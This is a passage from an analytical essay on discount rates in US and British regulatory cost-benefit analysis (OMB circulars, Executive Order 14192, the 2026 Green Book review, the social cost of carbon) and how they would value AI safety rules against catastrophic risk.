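It told agencies to account for lost investment by adjusting the cost instead of the discount rate, using a multiplier called the shadow price of capital. If a dollar of investment is worth $1.20 of consumption, a rule that displaces $100 million of investment costs $120 million. In *OMB Proposes Science-Based Guidance for Modernizing Regulatory Review*, the Union of Concerned Scientists welcomed the change as reflecting the latest economics.

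When a rule's benefits come late, the two methods require very different amounts for it to break even. With a shadow price of $1.20 and a 2% discount rate, the $100 million rule needs $217 million of benefits 30 years from now. At 7%, it needs $761 million. If the benefits come a century from now, it needs $869 million under the first method and $87 billion under the second.

Critics who wanted to keep a rate based on the return on capital could reply that the higher rate is correct. If $100 million would grow to $761 million in thirty years, then a rule that spends it to give the next generation $300 million of benefits leaves that generation poorer than investing the money would have. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, also attacked the idea of a social rate of time preference. In its *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget*, CEI argues that society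 is a collection of individuals and doubts that it has a time preference at all. On this view, OMB was using bond yields to make an ethical choice look like a measurement.

The ethical point is fair, but it applies just as much to a 7% rate taken from the returns on capital. The opportunity cost argument works only if the displaced investment keeps compounding. To turn $100 million into $761 million, the owners have to reinvest every dollar they earn for thirty years, and then the people whom the rule would have protected have to receive the money. In practice, the owners spend much of what they earn. Discounting at 7% for thirty years gives the same answer as discounting at 2% with a shadow price of about $4.20. For a century, the equivalent shadow price is about $120. Critics may be right that $1.20 is too low, but it is hard to defend a value that grows a hundredfold just because the benefits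 come later.

Gillingham advised OMB not to go back to 3% and 7%, and supported the shadow price. Cordes agreed that the shadow price was correct in principle but doubted that agencies would apply it consistently. In the passages that Blomquist quotes, none of the nine reviewers asks to keep 7%. According to Viscusi, even John Graham, who ran OIRA under George W. Bush, joined a public comment that proposed 3% and 5%.

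### A reward for risk that the benefits may not carry

The 7% rate also includes a reward for risk, which causes much the same problem as in pension accounting. A city that discounts pensions at its fund's expected return understates its debt, because that return includes a reward for risk but the city must pay the pensions however shares perform. Discounting a prevented disaster at 7% applies the same kind of reduction to a benefit that may be unrelated to the profits of American business. If the harm would strike during a slump, or cause one, even 2% is too high.

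Only part of the gap between 2% and 7% is a reward for risk, however. The 7% return is measured before tax, and the tax is a real gain to the public. Some protective rules also have a positive beta, so the discount rate for their benefits should include some risk premium. William Pizer, another reviewer, suggested adding about one percentage point to the risk-free rate for an ordinary rule, which gives 3%, and testing 2% and 4.5% as alternatives.

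OMB's 2023 circular preferred to account for risk by adjusting the benefits rather than the discount rate. It replaced the 2003 presumption that society is indifferent to risk with a formula that sets the Ramsey rule's μ at 1.4.

This change could matter a great deal for catastrophes. Suppose a country faces a 1% chance of losing half its consumption. The expected loss is 0.5% of consumption, and an agency following the 2003 default would count only that. With a μ of 1.4, people would give up about 0.8% of consumption to remove the risk. If the disaster would destroy 90% of consumption, the expected loss is 0.9% and people would give up about 3.7%, roughly four times the expected loss. For a disaster expected within a few years, this adjustment would raise the estimated benefit of prevention more than any change in the discount rate would.

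Viscusi defends risk neutrality when losses are spread broadly across the population. His argument holds for a $10 billion loss, which comes to about $30 per American. But a loss of half the country's consumption, even if spread evenly, would halve each person's consumption.

### Falling rates for distant effects

Under the 2023 circular, agencies could also use lower discount rates for effects in the distant future. The default rate was 2.0% for effects up to 2079 and fell gradually to 1.1% for effects between 2164 and 2172.

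Uncertainty about future interest rates justifies a lower discount rate for more distant benefits. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. A dollar received in a century is worth 37 cents today at 1% and 5 cents at 3%, for an average of 21 cents. Discounting at the average rate of 2% would give only 14 cents. The single rate that gives 21 cents is about 1.6%. Over two centuries the equivalent rate falls to about 1.3%, because more of the average comes from the 1% case.

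Cordes accepted the logic but thought OMB had given little justification for its particular schedule, since the schedule's shape depends heavily on assumptions about future rates. The schedule might not matter much for AI risk, because it made no difference to any catastrophe expected before 2080.

### The 2025 reversal

The 2023 circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to all other final rules from January 2025. On 31 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), which directed OMB to revoke the circular and all its appendices and reinstate the 2003 version. The order contains no economic argument for the 7% rate.

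In April 2025, OMB also reversed its revision of Circular A-94, the companion guidance for federal spending programs. The budget director's memorandum, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought 2025), restored the 1992 version and revoked the appendix that had set out the 3.1% risk-adjusted rate. It kept the annual table of Treasury rates for leasing and similar decisions, in which OMB forecasts a real long-term interest rate of 2.0%. Agencies still test safety rules at the higher rates of 3% and 7%.

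The 2003 circular still appears to be in force in December 2026. In February, Cordes described it as the governing document, and no replacement seems to have followed. The wider requirement to do cost-benefit analysis also remains in place. In November, Speck (2026) reported in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* that two scholars at the Tax Law Center want OIRA to stop demanding this analysis for tax and transfer rules.

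An agency that wants to count a distant catastrophe can still use the 2003 circular's lower rate for later generations. It can also try to justify another rate, but would need good evidence. Viscusi warned in his review that courts can overturn an analysis because of its discount rate, and that citing OMB's guidance may not be enough to defend the choice of rate.

### The separate account at 7%

Executive Order 14192 created a second test, which a rule can fail even if its benefits exceed its costs. For each new regulation, an agency must identify at least ten existing ones to repeal, and the savings from repeals must offset the new rule's costs. OMB also limits the total cost each agency can add in a year. These calculations include costs and cost savings but not benefits such as lives saved, so preventing a catastrophe does not count in a rule's favor, whatever the discount rate.

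Agencies add up costs that last for different periods by assuming that most rules are permanent and discounting at 7%. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* illustrates this with a new regulation that costs $200 million a year forever and a one-year delay to a reporting requirement, which saves $200 million once. The two cancel out in the first year, but at 7% the permanent cost has a present value of $2.9 billion. The one-off saving is equivalent to only $14 million a year, the interest that $200 million would earn at 7%.

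OIRA states in a footnote that the choice of rate "does not tip the scales in favor of costs or cost savings." Its own example is a good test of this claim.

| Discount rate | Present value of $200 million a year forever | Yearly equivalent of a one-off $200 million | One-off savings that offset the permanent cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $2.9 billion | $14 million | about 14 |
| 3% | $6.7 billion | $6 million | about 33 |
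| 2% | $10 billion | $4 million | 50 |

At 7%, an agency can offset the permanent regulation with about 14 one-year delays, compared with 50 at 2%. In this case, a high rate helps the agency that wants to regulate.

The advantage reverses if the new rule has a one-off cost and the repeals bring permanent savings. Suppose an AI rule requires companies to spend $200 million once on secure computer systems. To offset that cost, the agency has to find permanent savings of $14 million a year at a 7% discount rate, but only $4 million a year at 2%.

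OIRA converts costs and savings to 2024 values at a 7% discount rate, so a permanent cost of $200 million a year counts as $187 million if it begins in 2025 but only $163 million if it begins in 2027. An agency can therefore offset the 2027 cost with repeals that save about $175 million a year starting in 2025. At a 2% rate, the repeals would need to save $192 million a year.

OIRA is right in a narrow sense. The discount rate favours neither costs nor savings in general, because either can come first, and a permanent cost and an equal permanent saving that start together cancel out at any discount rate. But the rate can easily determine whether the costs and savings of a particular package of rules balance.

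In the same footnote, OIRA acknowledges that the rate matters more in the cost-benefit analysis of a single rule, "where benefits never accrue substantially before costs." If benefits often come later than costs and never much earlier, a higher rate will usually count against regulating.

### A zero rate for irreversible harm

Some people thought even 2% was too high. In response to OMB's draft, the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, suggested a zero discount rate for some rules that involve irreversible harm (Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier, 2023, *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*).

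Winter and colleagues argue that discounting assumes a resource is worth more now because its owner can invest it and have more later. If a resource is gone for good, nobody can invest it or buy it back, so its value should stay the same from year to year. They cite the economist William Baumol, who in 1968 reserved low discount rates for irreversible losses. Their examples of actions that may be irreversible include releasing an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since copies can spread beyond anyone's control.

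One objection, from the legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Arden Rowell, is that a zero discount rate can lead governments to postpone protection. Suppose a government could spend $100 million to save 100 lives this year, or invest the money at 3% and save 103 lives next year. If lives count equally in both years, waiting looks better. The same reasoning applies every year, so the government never acts. This objection is weaker when the harm could occur during the delay. Waiting a year to secure an AI model might save 3% of the cost, but the savings would not justify the delay if someone stole the model in the meantime.

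Sunstein and Rowell also point out that a zero rate can reduce the prosperity that later generations inherit. It produces absurd totals too, because a loss of $1 million a year that never ends adds up to infinity, so preventing it would justify any finite cost.

The exception would also be hard to limit. Winter and colleagues want it for a narrow set of cases, but they would apply it to any rule that changes the probability of an irreversible harm. Every death is irreversible, so a rule on car brakes might qualify.

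A better approach would be to keep the ordinary discount rate and let the value of an irreplaceable thing rise over time, if there is evidence that people will value it more as they get richer. If its value rises by 2% a year and the discount rate is 2%, its present value is the same no matter how far in the future the benefit comes. This gives the result Winter and colleagues want for that one benefit, without changing how the agency discounts everything else.

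OMB did not adopt the zero rate, which would have mattered most for harms far in the future. Compared with a 2% rate, a zero rate makes a harm five years away count for about 10% more and a harm a century away count for about seven times as much.

Some of the institute's other proposals could matter more for a danger that is close but unlikely, because an agency that leaves a catastrophe out of its analysis values it at zero whatever the discount rate. Winter and colleagues asked OMB to set a minimum period for every analysis and to make clear that agencies should count catastrophic threats even when their probability is very low. They also wanted agencies to include future generations when studying who gains and who loses, and OIRA to review any rule that might raise or lower catastrophic risk, even if its ordinary costs were small.

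### Rules that nobody proposes

*Catastrophic Risk Review* (Livermore 2022), an earlier paper from the institute, argues that the main obstacle is procedural, because OIRA mostly reacts to what agencies send it. OIRA can stop a bad rule that an agency proposes, but if no agency proposes a good one, there is nothing to review and nobody has to estimate the cost of doing nothing.

This matters mainly if agencies sometimes regulate less than they could. Livermore thinks they do, especially for catastrophic risks, and that economists who argue otherwise are describing a caricature. Lawsuits and procedural requirements make action expensive, while courts rarely punish inaction. Many of the people at risk live abroad or haven't been born, so they can't vote. When he wrote, no agency had taken a leading role on advanced AI comparable to the EPA's on pollution.

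Livermore proposed that OIRA should look for catastrophic risks itself and compare the costs and benefits of possible responses. OIRA has done similar work before. Under George W. Bush, it sent agencies a dozen public letters urging them to act, including one that pressed the Food and Drug Administration to require trans-fat labels on food. Under Barack Obama, it coordinated a review of existing rules that led to several hundred initiatives, with promised savings of billions of dollars. Livermore admits that such efforts may have diverted agencies from better projects, and that OIRA would need more money and staff.

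He also thinks some measures against catastrophe would pass a cost-benefit test under the methods agencies already use. If so, a lower discount rate would do little for those measures until someone proposed them. Executive Order 14192 has since made that harder, because an agency proposing a rule must now identify ten others to repeal and find enough savings to cover the new rule's cost. The order exempts regulations that concern a military, national security or homeland security function, so an AI safety rule might avoid the requirement if an agency could justify it on those grounds.

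## The British Treasury's 2026 review and a lower rate for protection against disasters

British officials use one discount rate, whereas American agencies must test most major rules at two. In October 2026 the Treasury cut the British rate from 3.5% to 3%, on the advice of Freeman and Groom, the economists it had commissioned to review the subject. They also proposed a rate of 1.5% for projects that protect society against disasters. If an AI safety rule qualified for that rate, preventing a harm 30 years away would be valued 55% more highly than at 3%.

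### The old 3.5% rate

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013, last updated 28 October 2026) is the manual for weighing the costs, benefits and risks of government proposals. Departments must follow it when they plan significant public spending. It also covers regulatory impact assessments, the British name for regulatory impact analyses. A rule requiring AI companies to test their models would therefore go through the same calculation as a new railway, although companies rather than taxpayers would pay for the tests.

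HM Treasury explains in a policy paper for the review that the manual used a social opportunity cost rate until 2003. That practice began with a worry in the early 1970s that nationalised industries earned less than private firms. In 2003 the Treasury switched to a social time preference rate of 3.5%. One percentage point of that came from L, a term for "catastrophic" risk.

In its February 2026 guidance, HM Treasury describes L as an allowance for unpredictable risks that appraisals normally leave out, such as disruption from a natural disaster unrelated to the project. L also included a small premium for systemic risk, because the benefits of most projects rise and fall with people's incomes. Freeman and Groom instead list its contents as existential risk, the risk that individuals die, and the risk that a project becomes obsolete, in unspecified quantities.

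These risks have little in common. A bus station may become useless if the town's jobs move elsewhere, but that risk affects one project, and the analyst can allow for it by lowering the expected benefits. A catastrophe that ended British society would wipe out the benefits of every project at once. If all of L stood for the yearly chance of such a catastrophe, the Treasury would have been assuming a 26% chance of it within 30 years and a 63% chance within a century, which nobody seems to have believed. But since the Treasury did not break L down, a department could not tell how much of the 1% applied to its own project, or remove the part that made no sense for a rule meant to prevent catastrophe.

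### How the reviewers reached 3%

Freeman and Groom kept the Ramsey rule and changed most of the numbers in it. The old growth figure of 2.0% was the average for 1949 to 1999. They cut it to 1.5%, which is closer to official forecasts and to the record of the past 50 years. They raised μ from 1.0 to 1.25, the middle of the plausible range, and recommended the same value for comparing rich and poor people who are alive today. At 1.25, an extra pound counts for about 2.4 times as much when it goes to someone with half the income. They left pure time preference at 0.5% and added a new term of −0.5% for rare disasters:

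r = 0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%

The new term reflects precautionary saving. Suppose, for illustration, that each year brings a 1-in-180 chance of a disaster that cuts everyone's consumption by 40%. With a μ of 1.25, an extra pound would be worth about 1.89 times as much to people living through the disaster (0.6^(−1.25)). That chance raises the average worth of a pound next year by about 0.5%, so people should accept a return half a percentage point lower on a safe investment. Freeman and Groom's technical annexes use catastrophe models from the economists Robert Barro, Robert Pindyck and Neng Wang.

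They rounded 1.875% up to 2% after comparing it with other evidence. In June 2026, inflation-linked British government bonds yielded between 1.7% and 2.2% above inflation, depending on their length. A few years earlier these yields had been far below the Green Book's rate, partly because the Bank of England was buying bonds. Freeman and Groom think a large gap between the two suggests that the growth forecast may be out of date, and they want an early review if real yields stay negative for long.

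They added a risk premium of 1% to the 2%. Governments have often used no premium, relying on the Arrow–Lind theorem, according to which each person's share of a project's risk is too small to matter when the government spreads it over millions of taxpayers. This is true of a risk like a bad contractor, but not of a recession, which hits all taxpayers and most projects at once.

The size of the premium is harder to establish, because the estimates of 0.5% from time preference and 1.9% from financial markets are far apart. Respondents to Freeman and Groom's survey suggested about 1%, and the premiums in comparable foreign guidance are mostly between 0% and 2%. Freeman and Groom chose 1%. L therefore kept its old value of 1%, but it now represents the tendency of an ordinary project to pay off in good times.

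Both the old and the new rates fall for more distant years. The new standard rate is 3% for the first 30 years, 2.5% for years 31 to 75 and 2.25% for years 76 to 125. These are forward rates, each applying only to the years in its own band, so a benefit in year 31 is discounted at 3% for 30 years and at 2.5% for one. If 2.5% applied to all 31 years, a benefit of £100 in year 31 would be worth £47 today, more than the £41 for the same benefit a year earlier.

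Freeman and Groom set this schedule using records of British consumption from 1830 to 2025. They found that the rate should decline mainly because growth might settle at a permanently lower level. Ordinary booms and slumps justify very little of the decline. Many of the people they surveyed expect growth to drift down from 1.5% to 1% over the next century.

The table applies the three schedules to £100 million of prevented harm.

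| Harm prevented in | Old schedule (from 3.5%) | New standard schedule (from 3%) | Proposed social insurance schedule (from 1.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | £84 million | £86 million | £93 million |
| Year 30 | £36 million | £41 million | £64 million |
| Year 60 | £15 million | £20 million | £47 million |
| Year 100 | £5 million | £8 million | £34 million |

The cut from 3.5% to 3% raises the present value of these harms far less than the move to the social insurance schedule does. For a harm five years away, even that move adds only about 8%.

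### Why protection can carry a negative premium

Freeman and Groom define social insurance projects as public measures against severe risks to society as a whole, with their highest returns "during periods of acute macroeconomic decline." Their examples are pandemic preparedness, protection in wartime, and counter-terrorism to prevent the largest attacks. Most of the benefit comes in a few very bad years. For these projects, they would replace the usual premium of 1% with one of −0.5%, but a department would have to persuade the Treasury that its project qualified.

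As with fire insurance, the sign is negative because a pound matters much more to people who have just become poor. The disaster that cuts consumption by 40% shows this more clearly if we raise its chance in some future year to 2%. We can then compare four projects that each bring an average benefit of £1 in that year.

| Project | When people benefit | Worth compared with a certain £1 |
|---|---|---|
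| Safe bond | Always | £1.00 |
| Toll road | Only if there is no disaster | £0.98 |
| Emergency food store | Only after a disaster | £1.86 |
| Programme that makes the disaster less likely | When it averts a disaster | £1.34 |

The food store has to deliver £50 of relief in a disaster to be worth £1 on average, and all of it arrives when people are poorest. They would therefore pay £1.86 for the store, which means accepting a return below the risk-free rate.

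Prevention is worth less per pound than relief because, while some of the money it saves keeps people in hardship from becoming destitute, some only makes comfortable people slightly more comfortable. Averaged over the whole loss, the gain is £1.34 per pound. This is the more relevant figure for most AI safety rules, which are meant to prevent disasters rather than relieve them.

A premium of −0.5% a year is a crude way to express either value, because its effect compounds over time. Compared with the 2% risk-free rate, a 1.5% rate adds 2.5% to the value of a benefit five years away and 16% to one 30 years away. In the example, the value of preventing the disaster should rise by 34% in both cases, since the victims would be just as poor in five years as in 30. To produce that increase through the discount rate alone, an analyst would need a rate of about −4% for a disaster five years away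 and about 1% for one 30 years away.

Multiplying the benefit by 1.34 and then discounting it at 2% would be better, and Freeman and Groom also accept this approach. For anyone who expects an AI catastrophe within a few years, the choice between the two methods matters more than the choice between 3% and 1.5%.

### Sensitivity tests and transformational projects

For proposals with effects beyond 50 years, the old guidance required analysts to do a second calculation without pure time preference, which lowered the starting rate to 3%, and to explain the difference in the results. A benefit of £1 billion in year 100 was worth £51 million today in the ordinary calculation and £77 million in the second. HM Treasury treated the £26 million gap as an estimate of the wealth that pure time preference transfers from future people to present ones.

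Freeman and Groom want to end such tests. They argue that a present value is an expected change in welfare and should be one number based on the Treasury's best judgment. For projects that affect later generations, they want departments to publish the undiscounted costs and benefits year by year, so that ministers can discuss fairness separately.

There is a good case for this, because a department that can show several rates can draw attention to the one that suits it, and the record of American pension funds suggests that some would. A minister who wants to know whether a rule protects people in 2035 or in 2095 also learns more from the undiscounted figures. But Freeman and Groom also write that long-term appraisals are hypersensitive to the discount rate and that nobody can estimate the perfect rate without error. Those are normally reasons to show how much the result depends on the rate.

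The review's exception for social insurance makes the problem worse. A rule might cost £50 million now and prevent an expected £100 million of harm in 30 years. That benefit is worth £41 million today at a 3% discount rate, so the rule fails, but £64 million at 1.5%, so it passes. The result depends on whether the Treasury classes the rule as social insurance, and a reader who saw only one figure would not know that. Dropping the second rate would be easier to defend if departments had to say how close the decision on classification was.

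Freeman and Groom think no standard discount rate is suitable for the largest projects. They recommend "explicit welfare analysis" for transformational projects, which may change the growth of the whole economy, and for any effects more than 125 years away. In such an analysis, officials describe the possible futures with and without the project, estimate how well off people would be in each, and weight these estimates by the probability of each future.

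A hypothetical rule would slow AI development. Today's consumption is 100. Without the rule, consumption in some future year has a 98% chance of being 120 and a 2% chance of falling to 40 because of a disaster. The rule would halve the chance of disaster but lower consumption in the good outcome to 119.

Average consumption is 118.4 without the rule and 118.2 with it, so a test based on expected money would reject the rule. With a μ of 1.25, however, people would consider the gamble without the rule as good as a certain 117.0 and the gamble with it as good as a certain 117.5, so the rule makes them better off. The calculation compares two versions of the same year, so discounting does not affect which version is better. An analyst adding up welfare across years would discount only for pure time preference, at 0.5%, because the welfare figures already reflect how rich people are.

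This method takes more work, and its answer is only as reliable as the list of futures it uses. It suits a major law on advanced AI better than a minor reporting requirement. Freeman and Groom apply the same principle of proportionality throughout and would not ask for a detailed welfare analysis of every small scheme.

### What the Treasury adopted

The Treasury announced on 4 September 2026 that it would lower the rate, according to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026). It published a response to the review on 28 October, as EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026) reported, and changed the Green Book's approach to discounting the same day.

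The chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the 3% rate in his budget statement. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five more in part, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. They also promised to review the rate every five years.

The 3% rate and the regular reviews are therefore government policy. It is unclear from that tally whether ministers accepted the 1.5% social insurance rate in full, in part or not at all. A department that wants to use the 1.5% rate should first check the formal response, which HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026) lists beside the review. Until then, it is safest to treat the rate as a proposal, though the economic argument for it does not depend on whether ministers accepted it.

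A working group of the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), the British professional body, liked the proposal. Its paper *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026) says social insurance deserves further attention, and gives flood defences, climate adaptation and public health preparedness as examples.

Flood defences are a doubtful example. A flood is terrible for the people whose homes it damages, but it can happen in a boom, and it usually leaves the country as a whole about as rich as before. It also does more damage when there is more property to ruin. Freeman and Groom's stricter test is whether the benefits come when society is in decline. Protection against many AI accidents, such as a £10 billion power cut caused by a faulty AI system, would fail that test too.

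### An AI disaster in an ordinary economy

Some AI safety rules look like strong candidates for the lower rate. For example, a rule that stopped AI models from helping terrorists make a biological weapon would resemble both pandemic preparedness and counter-terrorism. Whether other rules qualify depends on how rich people would be when the disaster came. The examples below extend Freeman and Groom's reasoning to three kinds of AI disaster, using invented numbers.

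In one scenario, the economy has grown at its usual pace until attackers use AI to shut down power and payments for months, and consumption falls by 40%. This is the disaster in the earlier table, so preventing it is worth £1.34 for each £1 of expected loss. A rule to prevent such an attack should qualify for the lower rate, but if the attack might come within 30 years, a rate of 1.5% would still undervalue the rule.

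The extra value shrinks quickly if the disaster is milder. Preventing a 5% fall in consumption is worth only about 3% more than the expected loss. There is little reason to give a rule against a disaster of that size a negative premium, but good reason to exempt it from the standard premium of +1%, unless the harm it prevents tends to come in good times. Discounted at the 2% risk-free rate, £100 million of harm in 30 years counts for £55 million, compared with £41 million at 3% and £64 million at 1.5%. Removing the standard premium, which should never have applied to such a rule, therefore accounts for more than half of the gain from social insurance status.

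Freeman and Groom would in principle allow this as well. Their other exception lets a department use a premium based on its own project's beta if it can show that the adjustment is practical, proportionate and based on evidence. They add that good evidence on the betas of British public projects is lacking. For a kind of disaster that has never happened, there are no past payoffs from which to estimate a beta.

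Deaths need separate treatment because a disaster could kill a million people but leave the survivors' incomes largely unchanged, so an extra pound would be worth no more to them than before. Under the February guidance, HM Treasury already discounted effects on life and health at 1.5%, reasoning that a year of life does not lose value as people get richer. Officials could therefore use a low rate for deaths without any argument about insurance.

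Freeman and Groom would abolish the separate health rate. They would put a money value on health, let that value rise with incomes, and discount it at the same rate as everything else. At the new 3% rate, if the value rises by 2% a year, which they consider an acceptable default, a death prevented in 30 years counts for 75% as much as one prevented today. Under the old health rate it counted for 64%.

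An analyst could make a mistake by combining the two adjustments. If the value of a life rises by 2% a year and the discount rate is 1.5%, a death prevented in 30 years counts for 16% more than one prevented today. But the 2% is based on the assumption that people will be richer, which conflicts with the assumption behind the 1.5% that the benefit comes when they are poorer. The analyst should instead estimate what people would pay to avoid the risk of death in the future where the disaster happens.

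### A disaster during an AI boom

AI might make people much richer before it causes a catastrophe, which can change the sign of the premium. Suppose there is an even chance that AI has tripled consumption 30 years from now, from 100 to 300. AI is powerful enough to cause the disaster only in that boom, and the disaster again cuts consumption by 40%. Consumption would fall from 300 to 180, which is still far higher than it would be without the boom.

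Because the people who lose are rich, each pound they lose matters less. Preventing £1 of expected loss is worth only about 55% as much as £1 that is certain to arrive in either future. Over 30 years, this is equivalent to adding two percentage points to the risk-free rate, which gives a discount rate of about 4%. The rule would not qualify as social insurance, and even the standard 3% rate would be too low for it.

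This argument against spending money on AI safety is weaker than it sounds, because the boom disaster also destroys three times as much consumption, 120 units rather than 40. After accounting for both the size of the loss and the value of each pound, the boom disaster reduces welfare by about three quarters as much as the ordinary one. If μ were exactly 1.0, the two would be equally bad, because a 40% loss would hurt people by the same amount however rich they were.

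An analyst who bases the size of the loss on today's economy but the discount rate on the boom will therefore undervalue prevention by a factor of three. Freeman and Groom found a milder version of this mistake in Britain, where some departments assumed a growth rate for a project's benefits that differed from the one built into the discount rate.

In this example, the premium becomes negative again if the disaster destroys more than about four fifths of consumption, because even after a boom, people then end up much poorer than they would have been without AI. A war or an engineered pandemic that broke supply chains everywhere might destroy that much, but a financial crash in the AI industry probably would not.

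The result also changes if only a few people get rich. Average consumption could triple while most households stayed at 100, and a disaster that cut those households to 60 would hurt them as much as in the ordinary economy. Freeman and Groom ask the Treasury to consider whether to use average or median consumption when it weights benefits to rich and poor people. In an unequal AI boom, that choice could determine whether the premium is positive or negative.

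Which case fits best depends partly on timing. AI models that help terrorists could cause a disaster before AI has raised wages much, so the ordinary economy fits rules against near-term misuse better. The boom matters more for rules about systems that may run much of the economy decades from now.

### Extinction

The insurance argument depends on a disaster leaving survivors who badly need money, and extinction leaves no survivors. A rule that prevents extinction benefits people who go on living in whatever economy they would have had anyway. If that economy is prosperous, the benefits come in good times. Read literally, Freeman and Groom's definition would give a stockpile of vaccines a lower discount rate than a rule that prevented human extinction.

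Explicit welfare analysis handles extinction better, but it needs a value for being alive, which can't be derived from the discount rate. With a μ of 1.25, the usual formula for a person's welfare at consumption c is −4 × c^(−0.25). This is negative at every level of consumption, while a world without people scores zero, so the unadjusted formula treats extinction as an improvement. Economists correct this by adding a constant for the value of being alive. The constant doesn't change how much welfare rises when people get a little richer, so it has no effect on μ, growth or the discount rate. Two officials could therefore agree on a 2% rate and still disagree by any amount about how bad extinction would be.

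Freeman and Groom have turned L into a risk premium, so an analyst who thinks there is some chance of extinction each year should now include that chance in the list of possible futures, where the analysis can show a rule reducing it.

In their discussion of environmental losses, Freeman and Groom add that irreversible outcomes, including extinction and lock-in, are better suited to a "real options" approach, which values the ability to decide later with more information. Suppose a regulator can let a company release an AI model now, or wait a year for more tests at a cost of £1 billion in lost sales. The tests have a 5% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise cause £50 billion of irreversible damage. Waiting therefore avoids an expected loss of £2.5 billion, which is more than it costs. If the damage would come a year from now, discounting it at 3% instead of 1.5% lowers the value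 of the avoided loss by less than 2%.

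## The social cost of carbon as a precedent for distant and uncertain harm

Governments have tried harder to price climate change than any other distant, worldwide and possibly catastrophic harm. The social cost of carbon is the monetary value of the damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide. US agencies have used such estimates since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). An agency multiplies the value by the tons of carbon dioxide a rule would prevent and adds the result to the rule's benefits.

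To estimate the social cost of carbon, economists run a model of the climate and the economy twice, the second time with extra emissions. They record how much less people consume in each later year, discount those losses and add them up.

The discount rate strongly affects the social cost of carbon because carbon dioxide warms the planet for centuries. Suppose a ton does $1 of damage next year, and the damage grows by 1% a year with the economy, forever. Its present value is $17 at a 7% discount rate, $50 at 3% and $100 at 2%. A low rate makes the estimate more sensitive to other assumptions. If the damage grows by 1.5% a year instead, the value at 2% doubles to $200, while the value at 7% rises only to $18.

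### Official values from $1 to $190

The table gives the main federal values for a ton emitted in 2020.

| Administration | Damage counted | Discount rate | Value per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2016 | Worldwide | 3% | $42 |
| Trump, first term | United States only | 3% | About $7 |
| Trump, first term | United States only | 7% | About $1 |
| Biden, 2021 | Worldwide | 3% | $51 |
| Biden, 2023 (EPA) | Worldwide | 2% | $190 |
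| Trump, second term | None | None | No official value |

The $42 and $51 figures are the same estimate, because the Biden administration restated Obama's figure in newer prices. The Daily Climate's *Trump White House tells agencies to ignore climate costs when writing rules* gives a range of $42 to $190 under the two presidents.

During Trump's first term, agencies cut the social cost of carbon by a factor of about seven by counting only damage inside the United States, with the discount rate still at 3%. Raising the rate to 7% cut it by roughly the same factor again. At any discount rate, counting only domestic damage would shrink the estimated harm from a worldwide disaster by the same proportion whether the disaster was expected next year or in a century.

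A lower discount rate and newer climate science and damage estimates together raised the social cost of carbon from $51 to $190. At a 2.5% rate, the 2021 value was $76 and the EPA's 2023 value was $120, so the newer science and damage estimates account for an increase of nearly 60%. Lowering the rate from 3% to 2% accounts for the rest, and would have more than doubled the value by itself. This split is approximate because the EPA's 2023 rates fall over time, and 2.5% is only the starting rate.

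American vehicles cause about $415 billion of climate damage a year at the EPA's 2023 values, according to Columbia Law School's *Responding to EPA's Claim that U.S. Motor Vehicle Emissions*. At $7 a ton, the same emissions would count as roughly $15 billion of damage.

### Stern against Nordhaus

Stern's 2006 review called for deep and immediate cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who built the DICE model of climate and the economy, objected in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006) that this advice depended on a single number.

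Both economists set μ at 1. According to UK government guidance, Stern took that value from the Green Book. He did not use the book's value for δ, and instead set it at 0.1% a year, a small allowance for the chance that humanity dies out. With his growth forecast of 1.3%, the Ramsey rule gives a discount rate of 1.4%.

Nordhaus started δ at 3% and let it fall to about 1% over 300 years. He chose 3% because adding 2% for growth gives 5%, which matches the return on capital. A dollar of damage a century away counts for 25 cents at a discount rate of 1.4% and less than one cent at 5%.

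He then put Stern's δ into his own model. His prices are per ton of carbon, and a ton of carbon makes about 3.67 tons of carbon dioxide, so the last column converts them to prices per ton of carbon dioxide.

| Calculation | δ | μ | Per ton of carbon | Per ton of CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's standard run | 3%, falling | 1 | $17.12 | $4.67 |
| Nordhaus's model with Stern's δ | 0.1% | 1 | $159 | $43 |
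| Stern's δ with a higher μ | 0.1% | 2.25 | $19.55 | $5.33 |
| Stern's own estimate | 0.1% | 1 | $311 | $85 |

Changing δ alone multiplied the price by nine, so the dispute is mostly about δ. Nordhaus could not explain the remaining gap between $159 and $311, because he and Stern used different models.

But a low δ does not guarantee a high carbon price. When Nordhaus raised μ to 2.25, the discount rate rose back to about 4.6% and the price fell almost to its original level. Someone who weighs all generations equally can still favour modest emissions cuts if they also think an extra dollar matters much less to richer people.

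Nordhaus tested Stern's parameters on a deliberately trivial harm, one that costs 0.01% of output every year from 2200 onward. He calculated that, under those parameters, people today should pay 15% of a year's world consumption, about $7 trillion, to prevent it, or about $1 trillion if the harm had only a 10% chance of happening. He worried that military powers using such a low discount rate might start wars over "speculative futuristic technologies three centuries ahead."

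That is a good argument against letting distant and endless harms dominate policy. It is weaker against spending to prevent an AI disaster 20 years away, because the harm from that disaster counts at 76% of its full value with a 1.4% discount rate and 38% with a 5% rate.

Nordhaus's method also has a weakness. The 5% return on capital includes a reward for risk, which he acknowledged and set aside. If he had matched a risk-free rate of 2% with the same growth and μ, δ would have been zero, slightly below Stern's figure. Much of the dispute therefore repeats the one over pensions, with Nordhaus using something like an expected return and Stern something like a risk-free rate. Unlike pension payments, though, climate damage isn't fixed in advance, so choosing a rate requires estimating how risky the benefits of cutting emissions are.

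### Rich futures and poor ones

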